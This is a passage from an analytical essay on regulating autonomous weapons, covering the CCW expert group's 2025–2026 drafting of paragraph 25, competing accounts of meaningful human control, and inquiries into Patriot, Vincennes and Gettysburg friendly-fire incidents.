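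How much this matters depends on what "identify" means, and Sari found at least five meanings in the talks. If it means making a legal finding that something is a military objective, arguably no machine can do it, and paragraph 25 would cover no weapons, which can't be what delegations intended. If it means matching an object to a profile, any weapon that selects targets by profile also identifies them, so the last two versions cover the same profile-matching weapons. Adding "identify" might still exclude a mine, whose pressure plate reacts to weight without recognising anything.

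Sari thinks people have spent too much effort on these verbs and the words that join them. A machine never identifies or selects a target entirely on its own, because a person has first chosen the category it looks for. He would define the weapon as one for which the operator picks the category and the system finds a particular member of it. Subparagraph (a), as the chair explained it, comes close to this definition and distinguishes the Geran from the sentry robot better than "identify" does.

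### How large a specific group can be

The chair's explanation sets no numerical limit on the size of a formation. The formation that officers identify might be three tanks or an armoured brigade with hundreds of vehicles. A commander who wanted to avoid the label could describe every vehicle in a district as part of an enemy brigade.

One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the planners could have said, before launch, if any given object was in the group. Suppose they photograph a petrol station, mark its four propane tanks and load the pictures into a drone. They have determined a group, even if the drone's software selects which of the four tanks to hit. The software should ignore a tanker lorry that pulls in later, because it isn't on their list. If they instead program the drone to attack fuel equipment at the station, they have described a class, and the lorry may become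 a target although nobody has ever seen it. A long list can still determine a group, because size matters less than whether the list was closed before launch.

According to the investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike, operators chose the station, and the code listed kinds of objects. Those kinds seem to form a class, which would put the drone inside paragraph 25. But if the operators had also loaded pictures of particular tanks, the drone might fall outside it, even though its airframe and computer would be the same. To tell which case applied, an investigator who had only the wreckage would need to recover both the mission data and the recognition software.

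Brazil's proposal concerns a further problem, which is that a closed list becomes harder to apply as time passes. A truck that can drive in any direction at speed v could be anywhere within a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

after time t. At 30 km/h, that is about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes and about 2,830 after an hour. If there is one similar truck for every ten square kilometres, the drone could mistake about 8 other trucks for the right one after ten minutes, and about 280 after an hour. The planners have chosen the same truck in both cases. After an hour, though, their choice does very little to determine which truck the drone hits, unless the drone has some way to recognise that individual vehicle. The understandings the chair put on record don't mention time or distance, so a weapon could stay outside the category on the strength of a choice that has stopped guiding it.

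### The objection to "operating together"

Sari's article in EJIL: Talk! calls paragraph 25 a mixed success. It mainly objects to the American request, because components can "operate together" much more loosely than they can be "functionally integrated". The latter phrase suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data help, but the battery can fire without them, so the station was not part of the weapon under that wording.

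The looser wording matters most for networks. One sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm it as a target, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. A minute later, a different combination of equipment may do the same. Sari argues that nobody could then say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The test is capability, so equipment might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, and Sari suggests that this duty might extend to equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. He says the broad scope isn't necessarily a flaw, but it isn't clear that governments intended it.

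It would also blur the boundary with decision-support systems. SIPRI wrote that the characterization in the GGE's rolling text would not cover them. A system that sends suggestions to an officer is still outside paragraph 25, because the officer intervenes. If the same system sends its output straight to a launcher that fires without approval, it appears to count as one of the components operating together.

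The chair replied that the new words mean the same as the old ones and avoid a term that delegations might understand differently. New Zealand had said much the same in the debate, stressing that the components operate together to make identification, selection and engagement possible. This answers the weather station example quite well, since the capability in paragraph 25 belongs to the whole combination and a station that reports the wind doesn't help to identify or select anything. It is also reasonable to include a networked computer that picks the target, even if it is a hundred kilometres from the launcher. Otherwise an army could take its launcher out of the category by moving the software to another building.

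It doesn't answer what to review when the combination keeps changing. The best reply to that is Ireland's argument that it is futile to try to agree on a watertight characterization before negotiations have begun. The ICRC took a similar view of the July draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and a sufficient starting point. But that draft still had the words "functionally integrated", so the ICRC's praise can't settle Sari's complaint about the wording that replaced them.

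Ireland's reply is persuasive as long as paragraph 25 remains a working text that governments can revise. It would be weaker if they copied the paragraph into a treaty, because they already interpret it differently from one another. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record before the adoption that it regards the characterization as purely descriptive. It added that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would review weapons only according to its own obligations. If Sari is right about how far the wording reaches, two armies could therefore buy the same network of cameras, computers and launchers, and only one would have to check whether the cameras are part of a weapon.

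## What meaningful human control requires

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons governments want to regulate, but not what people must do when using them. Most of the debate about those duties has been over "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to be answerable for each attack.

### A promise to Parliament

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British weapons-law group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published a month later, compared his promise with his own ministry's 2011 doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and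 reports what it finds to a supervisor. It called letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war.

Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 pointed out that nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters of its mission. If that were enough, even a fully autonomous weapon would satisfy the minister's promise. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Planners and operators would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for attacking a particular object. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack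 would be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control either. So "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude both a sentry robot that fires on its own and one whose guard approves whatever it flags.

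The phrase "individual attacks" comes from the law of war, whose rules on verification, proportionality and cancelling attacks apply to the people who plan or decide upon "an attack". The group Article 36 therefore argues that people must make a legal judgement about each attack, which may include several shots at several targets. Suppose a soldier switches a sentry robot to automatic fire on 1 March, and it kills one person on the 4th and another on the 19th. If the army counts the whole month as a single attack, one judgement on 1 March covers both deaths, although nobody knew anything about either person then. The group fears that autonomous weapons will lead people to define "attack" so broadly that the legal judgement becomes too general to protect civilians.

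People soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. Whether soldiers control the two machines depends on which meaning is used. They can switch off or unbolt a sentry robot, so they have good control over it as a piece of equipment, even if they have no say in whom it shoots. They have no control over a basic Geran after launch, but they have already chosen exactly what it will attack.

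### What the person deciding has to know

Scharre and Horowitz gave their own account in another 2015 paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They argued that the people who use a weapon must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must have tested it, and its operators must be trained well enough to control it effectively. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, they examined Article 36's paper and a statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, and concluded that informed action was central.

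On this account, a GPS-programmed drone is under meaningful human control even without a live link if the officer who approves the strike has good, recent evidence about the depot and understands how accurately the drone flies. The Belgrade bombing doesn't meet this standard because the people who approved it didn't know where the directorate was.

ICRAC's test was stricter. It required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any changes since the planning, time to deliberate, and a quick way to abort. A drone without a communications link can't pass this test, and neither can an artillery shell. Anyone who adopts it must either condemn weapons that armies have used for generations or explain why autonomous weapons should face a stricter test than shells. One possible explanation is that a person chose where the shell would land.

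A sentry robot with an approval button can fail even the easier test. Suppose its thermal camera has 480 rows of pixels and a zoomed-in view one degree high. At 2 km the picture covers about 35 metres from top to bottom, so each pixel covers about 7 cm and a standing man is about 25 pixels tall. A rifle or a hoe in his hands would appear as a line about 14 pixels long and one pixel wide. Even a well-trained, alert guard with plenty of time has no more information about the man than the robot has. If he presses the button, his decision is conscious but not informed. He could still exercise control by refusing to fire until the man came closer or a patrol had looked, provided his orders allowed him to wait.

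### Tracking and tracing

In their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it means to control anything that acts without constant steering. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that produced it was their own and would have responded to a good enough reason to act differently.

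Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the weapon's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

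We can test tracking by changing a fact and asking if the attack would change too. If refugees stop beside the fuel tanks, the officer who ordered the strike has a strong reason to call it off. He can cancel if someone sees them before launch, but once the drone has launched it flies on, so the attack no longer tracks his reasons.

A self-firing sentry robot can respond to some reasons until the moment it shoots. If an intruder raises his hands and the software recognises the gesture, the robot holds its fire. The drone can't do this if someone surrenders at its destination. But the robot can't respond to an intruder being lost or wanting to defect, because its sensors detect neither. It is better than the drone at reacting to late changes but much worse at taking account of who somebody is.

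A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. An officer who sends a drone to a depot he has studied satisfies tracing fairly easily, even though tracking ends at launch. With the robot, tracing can fail because knowledge is split between people. The engineer who set its detection threshold knows how often it flags farmers but may not know that the army has since switched it to automatic fire, while the guard knows about the switch but has never heard of the threshold.

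The theory doesn't specify which reasons a weapon has to track, or how reliably. This is a weakness, because no weapon responds to every reason its user might have. The theory is still useful because it tests more than whether a person touched a control. A guard who approves every alert is present at each attack, but if he would have approved the same alert for a farmer, his presence doesn't help the weapon track reasons.

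### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

The 2020 SIPRI and ICRC report *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes practical measures that armies can combine. Commanders can restrict the weapon by limiting its types of target, its operating time and the area it covers. They can control the surroundings by keeping civilians out with fences and warnings. They can also have someone supervise the weapon and step in when needed. How much of each measure an army needs depends on the circumstances, so a strict limit on area might partly make up for weak supervision.

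Article 36 explains why area and time matter. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, because people come and go in ways the commander couldn't foresee. The commander's intentions may also change.

If harmless people arrive at random at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, the chance that at least one arrives in an area A during a time t is

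P = 1 − e^(−λAt).

Suppose one harmless person arrives per square kilometre every ten hours, so λ is 0.1. A robot that watches one square kilometre has about a 10% chance of meeting such a person in an hour and a 91% chance in a day. For a drone that searches 50 square kilometres for an hour, the chance is over 99%. The formula multiplies area by time, so halving either has the same effect.

The formula also shows why a GPS-programmed drone can be acceptable despite its long flight. A warhead that endangers everyone within 50 metres covers only about 0.008 square kilometres, and the chance that someone arrives there during a 5.4-hour flight is about 0.4%. In a busy town, λ could be a thousand times higher and the chance would be nearly 99%, though some of those people would have left before the impact. The officer's control over the result depends heavily on where he sends the drone.

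### Judgement, control and the order of the words

The United States has long preferred to speak of human judgement rather than control. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. As an example, it said that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgement, a point on which Article 36 agrees.

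The directive also requires, more concretely, that an autonomous weapon complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. A GPS-programmed drone could easily meet the American standard if the planners had done their work. A self-firing sentry robot could also meet it if a commander had carefully judged the terrain, the operating hours and the likely intruders. However, a robot that selects people as targets would need a special review by senior officials, whereas the directive exempts supervised base defences that fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles.

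Other governments wanted control as well as judgement. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. Like the American "appropriate", "context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much is required. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that by March 2026 several states were pressing for binding language that would require such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

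In September the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript, records the debate. Israel supported the change because the original wording, as a single phrase, suggested that people had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Pakistan objected that if "human" applied only to judgement, a machine could be said to control itself. Norway was also sceptical but would accept the new order if the surrounding text made the human role clear. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, the campaigner Bonnie Docherty urged governments to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

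A more important disagreement concerned the next sentence of the chair's proposal, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack's anticipated effects would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that this determination would replace control. A commander could decide in good faith that an attack would be lawful and then launch a weapon that he had no means of keeping within the law. Ireland suggested adding that people must keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway read the Irish wording less strictly, as requiring that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law requires one, but not that they steer it all the time.

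A standard that requires only judgement is not enough, as Pakistan's complaint shows, because someone can think hard about an attack and still have no influence over how it turns out.

### Which measures survived

The drafts listed practical measures for exercising judgement and control. Governments kept changing the list until the last evening.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
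|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal duties | Included, with regard for ethics | Chain of command still in the draft of 3 September; ethics cut from the adopted text |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Still in the text under debate in the final week |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Included | Missing from the chair's proposal; several delegations asked for it back |
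| Use only against military objects | Included | Apparently gone before the final week |
| No significant change of mission without a person's approval | Included | Still in the text on the last evening |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Still in the text under debate in the final week |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems | Not included | Added during 2026, then cut from the adopted text |

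The adopted report kept the requirement. Presenting the report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair said it required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them and included "relevant measures". He didn't list the measures, so his summary doesn't show whether the report restored the limit on the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped the references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

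The loss of the restriction to military objects matters most for sentry robots because, read literally, the restriction would have ruled out automatic fire at people. In the September debate, the ICRC asked governments to restore an earlier limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military wherever they are. These are less likely to turn out to be civilian than a house that soldiers are using as a base.

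A cap on attacks would also restrain a sentry robot. Norway wanted someone to have to reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of attacks, as a practical way to keep its results in line with the commander's intentions. If the cap is one, a guard has to check the result of the first shot before the robot can fire again, so a robot with a badly set threshold can't go on to shoot everyone in a group of farmers. The cap would make no difference to a GPS-programmed drone, which can attack only once.

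The basic drone would have more trouble with deactivation. The December draft included a measure that people be able to deactivate weapons in time, or that the weapons be able to destroy or neutralise themselves. Paragraph 25 excludes the basic drone from this measure because people chose its target. If the measure did apply, a drone with no link and no such mechanism would fail it.

Turkey said before the adoption that it read the references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript of that evening. It added that the rule against changing the mission still lets a weapon act on its own within parameters a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

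Few governments in the September debate would have disputed Turkey's point about constant control. Norway and Pakistan, which wanted strong wording, accepted it, as did the ICRC. The ICRC also derives human control from existing law, so the claim that there is no new standard is less divisive than it seems. The disagreement is over what existing law requires. For the ICRC, users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Israel denied that IHL requires a human determination at all and said the text should focus on whether the result is lawful. Under Israel's reading, an army could leave a sentry robot on automatic for a month if it expected lawful results. The ICRC would ask how anyone could anticipate the intruders the robot would encounter in that time.

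### Deciding in advance and deciding live

People can control an attack before the weapon starts, by choosing the target and setting limits, or while it operates, by watching events and approving or stopping the attack. The basic GPS-programmed drone depends entirely on decisions made beforehand, whereas the sentry robot with an approval button depends mostly on a live decision.

In the debate on paragraph 25, one delegation objected to wording that would have made the moment of engagement part of the test. According to the UN transcript, it argued that what matters is who determines the target, because people make the critical judgement when they choose a specific one. This is a good reason to treat the GPS-programmed drone as under human control, but it doesn't show that the control lasts for the whole flight. Article 36 notes that information about the surroundings goes out of date, and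 that a weapon operating for a long time may need a way for people to intervene.

The law also supports this, though less than critics of the drone would like. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. Norway also cited the duty of constant care, which it reads as requiring people to reassess when circumstances change. But if a drone has no camera and no communications link, such problems may not become apparent to anyone. An army could therefore avoid the duty to cancel by choosing weapons that send back no information about the target. Under a fair standard, compliance would also depend on whether the army could reasonably have kept watch on the target, at least in places where people were likely to turn up.

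A live human decision prevents a wrong attack only if the picture shows the mistake, the person notices it and the order to stop arrives in time. If each condition is met in 80% of the cases where the previous ones are, about half of wrong attacks are prevented (0.8³ = 0.51). Better training improves only the person's performance, not the quality of the picture. Automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine's suggestion, lowers the figure further.

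Defenders of self-firing sentry robots can reasonably ask why the decisions people make before deploying one don't count as human control when those they make in programming a drone do. People decide less in advance with the robot, because nobody has chosen whom it will shoot, and the longer it runs, the more is left undecided.

Guards know more about whom a sentry robot will shoot if they tightly limit their use of its automatic mode. If they watch an armed column approach the fence, check that nobody else is near and switch the robot to automatic for ten minutes, they know almost as much about whom it will shoot as an artillery crew would know about its targets. If they left it in that mode overnight, it would apply a rule to whoever came along.

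Control before launch and control during flight work best together. If people study a depot before sending a drone to it, and the drone has a camera and a live link for the last few minutes, they can choose a specific target and still correct that choice. But an enemy can jam the link, so armies have to decide whether a drone that loses it should turn away or carry on.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

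Critics say that a requirement for "meaningful" human control can't be enforced because nobody has defined "meaningful". Any army can declare its own control meaningful, and an accuser has no fixed standard for disputing the claim.

Article 36 replies that the critics are focusing on the wrong word. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agreed on what control consists of, and "meaningful" was supposed to start that discussion. This answers the charge that the group chose its word badly, but it doesn't help a prosecutor until the discussion is finished.

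A better defence is that law often relies on standards instead of fixed rules. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm and demands "feasible" precautions without giving a number for either. Fixed rules would also produce odd results. A one-hour limit on autonomous operation would allow a weapon to hunt for people in a city for 55 minutes, but would forbid a ship from leaving its missile defences on for an afternoon in an empty sea.

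The comparison with careful driving has a weakness, though. Courts hear thousands of cases about careless drivers, and each one makes the standard a little clearer. Very few attacks in war reach a court, and armies keep much of the evidence secret, so a standard for those attacks can stay vague for decades. In 2013, for example, Article 36 noted that Britain published neither its weapon reviews nor its rules of engagement.

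The practical measures could supply what the courts don't, but governments disagree about whether they are obligations. In the September debate, the ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details vary. It pointed out that the measures were already general and set no maximum area or time. Canada and Israel saw them as tools to use where appropriate. Norway called the chair's introductory wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped governments reach consensus, but an investigator can't tell from it whether an army that skipped a measure broke a commitment. At the later preparatory meeting, Russia said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

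The vagueness objection is largely right about the September 2026 elements. It is much weaker against the idea of meaningful human control itself, because an army can turn that standard into exact orders. An order might allow a particular turret to fire automatically for two hours, only within a marked stretch of fence, and at no more than one target before an officer checks again. If the turret's log shows that it ran automatically for nine hours, a military court can rule on the breach without deciding what "meaningful" means.

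## How well people supervise weapons that can fire on their own

Published accounts of the SGR-A1 record no shootings, so sentry robots provide little evidence about how well guards catch a machine's mistakes. Air defence provides much more, because its crews have worked for decades with computers that detect, classify and track aircraft, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost second by second.

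Inquiries follow disasters, though, so they leave out the times an operator checked again and held fire. They can explain how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

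Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, a nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

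According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile. The two figures probably measure different things, since the longer one includes the interceptor's flight.

The mistake began in the Patriot's computer. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile had to cover the many types in use around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring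 battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

A person decided to fire, but had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. The crew's link to everyone who knew where the Tornado was had failed as badly as the classification software. The crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had taught them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

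The American investigation emphasised the transponder. It concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board didn't dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes.

### A second look that fired the missile

After a Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, commanders wanted a chance to check before a Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody switched it back to "ready".

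The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings on the shooting down of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, killing the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

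Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Central Command's summary may describe the same order by its effect. If Hawley is right, the human check that the Army added after the first accident set off the weapon in the second.

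He also says that there was no missile for anyone to have seen. Radar interference had created a false track, and the Patriot's interceptor, which searches with its own seeker near the end of its flight, found the F/A-18 instead. If so, the second battery's report may have been very weak confirmation, because the same kind of interference could have fooled both radars. The machine produced the false track, but the interceptor was launched because of a mismatch between what the officer intended and how the equipment was set. The officer meant "prepare", and the equipment was set to treat the order as "fire".

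An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The board expected crews who had been trained to trust the display to decide within seconds that it was wrong.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriot did well at its main job in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

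But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If a computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The real record was not far from this. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements hit allied jets.

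The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and the operators as trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The encrypted IFF mode also performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

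The board recommended giving operators more control. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision, so more control alone wouldn't have saved the aircraft. The board therefore also called for new displays, software and training. After the second accident, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody knows whether permission would have arrived in time to stop one.

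### Iran Air Flight 655

The computer was wrong in both Patriot accidents, but the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data from their computer.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The scheduled flight to Dubai had about 290 people on board. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes after takeoff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

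Aegis detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. American guidance in the Gulf at the time was to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the aircraft was presumed hostile from the start, much like an intruder in the demilitarized zone. An operator then checked its IFF signal. His equipment received replies from a particular distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter.

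The ship broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. The airliner's pilot didn't reply, and was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. Captain Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody followed this up.

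When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away, at more than 12,000 feet and still climbing steadily. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to a reading from about half a minute after the missiles struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

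The medical specialists who advised the inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". People convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort what they see to fit that belief. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have caught the mistake by glancing at the console in front of him, but he relied on the petty officer's reports, which he testified he "had no reason to doubt".

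Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was also directing the fight with the gunboats, with one gun jammed and the ship turning hard at 30 knots. General Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

The display design made the error harder to catch. Rogers's large screen showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, but it couldn't show altitude in real time, so he had to rely on what others told him. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the screen and making the IFF equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically. The main failure was still human, because the correct numbers were available on several consoles.

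The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. But leaving the decision to the computer would not necessarily have saved the passengers, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It accurately tracked a contact that had left an Iranian airfield, was heading for the ship and did not respond to warnings. An automatic rule to fire at any such contact at 20 miles would have killed the passengers about two minutes earlier than Rogers did.

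Among the reviewers, Crist thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive. If the chairman was right, the label "assumed enemy" and the airliner's silence were nearly enough by themselves to prompt the decision to fire. All of this comes from the American military's investigation of its own ship, which found no culpable conduct and blamed Iran for letting the flight take off into a battle. The U.S. Department of Defense even told Crist in a memorandum to withdraw the one censure he had issued. But the recordings contradict the American crew on the altitude and the IFF code, so the findings on those two points are more credible than the verdict on blame.

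### Five minutes in the Red Sea

A similar accident happened 36 years later. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that belonged to the aircraft carrier it was escorting. One missile hit a jet after its two crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target and exploded in the water. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025.

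Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the ship's IFF and the data network that shares aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks, and that the network was down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the two jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The crew had reason to expect such missiles because Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023.

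Then somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervised operations for the carrier's group, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Only an almost instant order could have saved the first jet, because the crew fired both missiles within about a minute. But the crew had also targeted a third F/A-18, and although they didn't fire on it, no ceasefire order protected it during those five minutes.

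As in Kuwait, the link failed first, and people then trusted it without checking. The inquiry found the accident entirely avoidable. It also heard complaints about rushed training. The carrier and the cruiser had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one official said that when something went wrong in an exercise, they had to move on to the next item instead of trying it another way.

### The difficulty of watching a machine

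In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the study that followed, thinks this can't be done reliably. People find it hard to concentrate for long when nothing unusual happens. Automation gives them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, and they gradually lose the practical skill they would need to take over.

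The armed forces had also worsened the Patriot crews' automation bias, which is usually described as a weakness in how people think. They taught the crews to trust the system, and their training rewarded crews for carrying out drills quickly. Hawley says an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even with somebody at the controls.

He had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, and he says an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is his personal account, and his warnings went unheeded, so he may overstate how clear the danger was beforehand. However, the Defense Science Board independently criticised the same habit of trusting the software.

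The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and trained them on situations like those of 2003. This is the most promising kind of human review because it gives operators specific things to check. But Hawley saw only partial improvement. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced situations they hadn't practised.

He does not want people to approve every shot. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who insist on checking each one may be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. He advises crews to learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. That takes years in the job, and under Army personnel rules, operators tend to move to other jobs before they have learned this.

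### Ten seconds to decide

Only part of the time between an alert and the last moment to fire is available for thinking. Suppose the total is ten seconds. The figures below are invented, but each step takes some time in every real system.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The computer confirms the track and displays the alert | 1 |
| The operator turns from another task and finds the alert | 2 |
| The operator tells an officer, who replies | 3 |
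| The operator works the control | 1 |
| Left for judgement | 3 |

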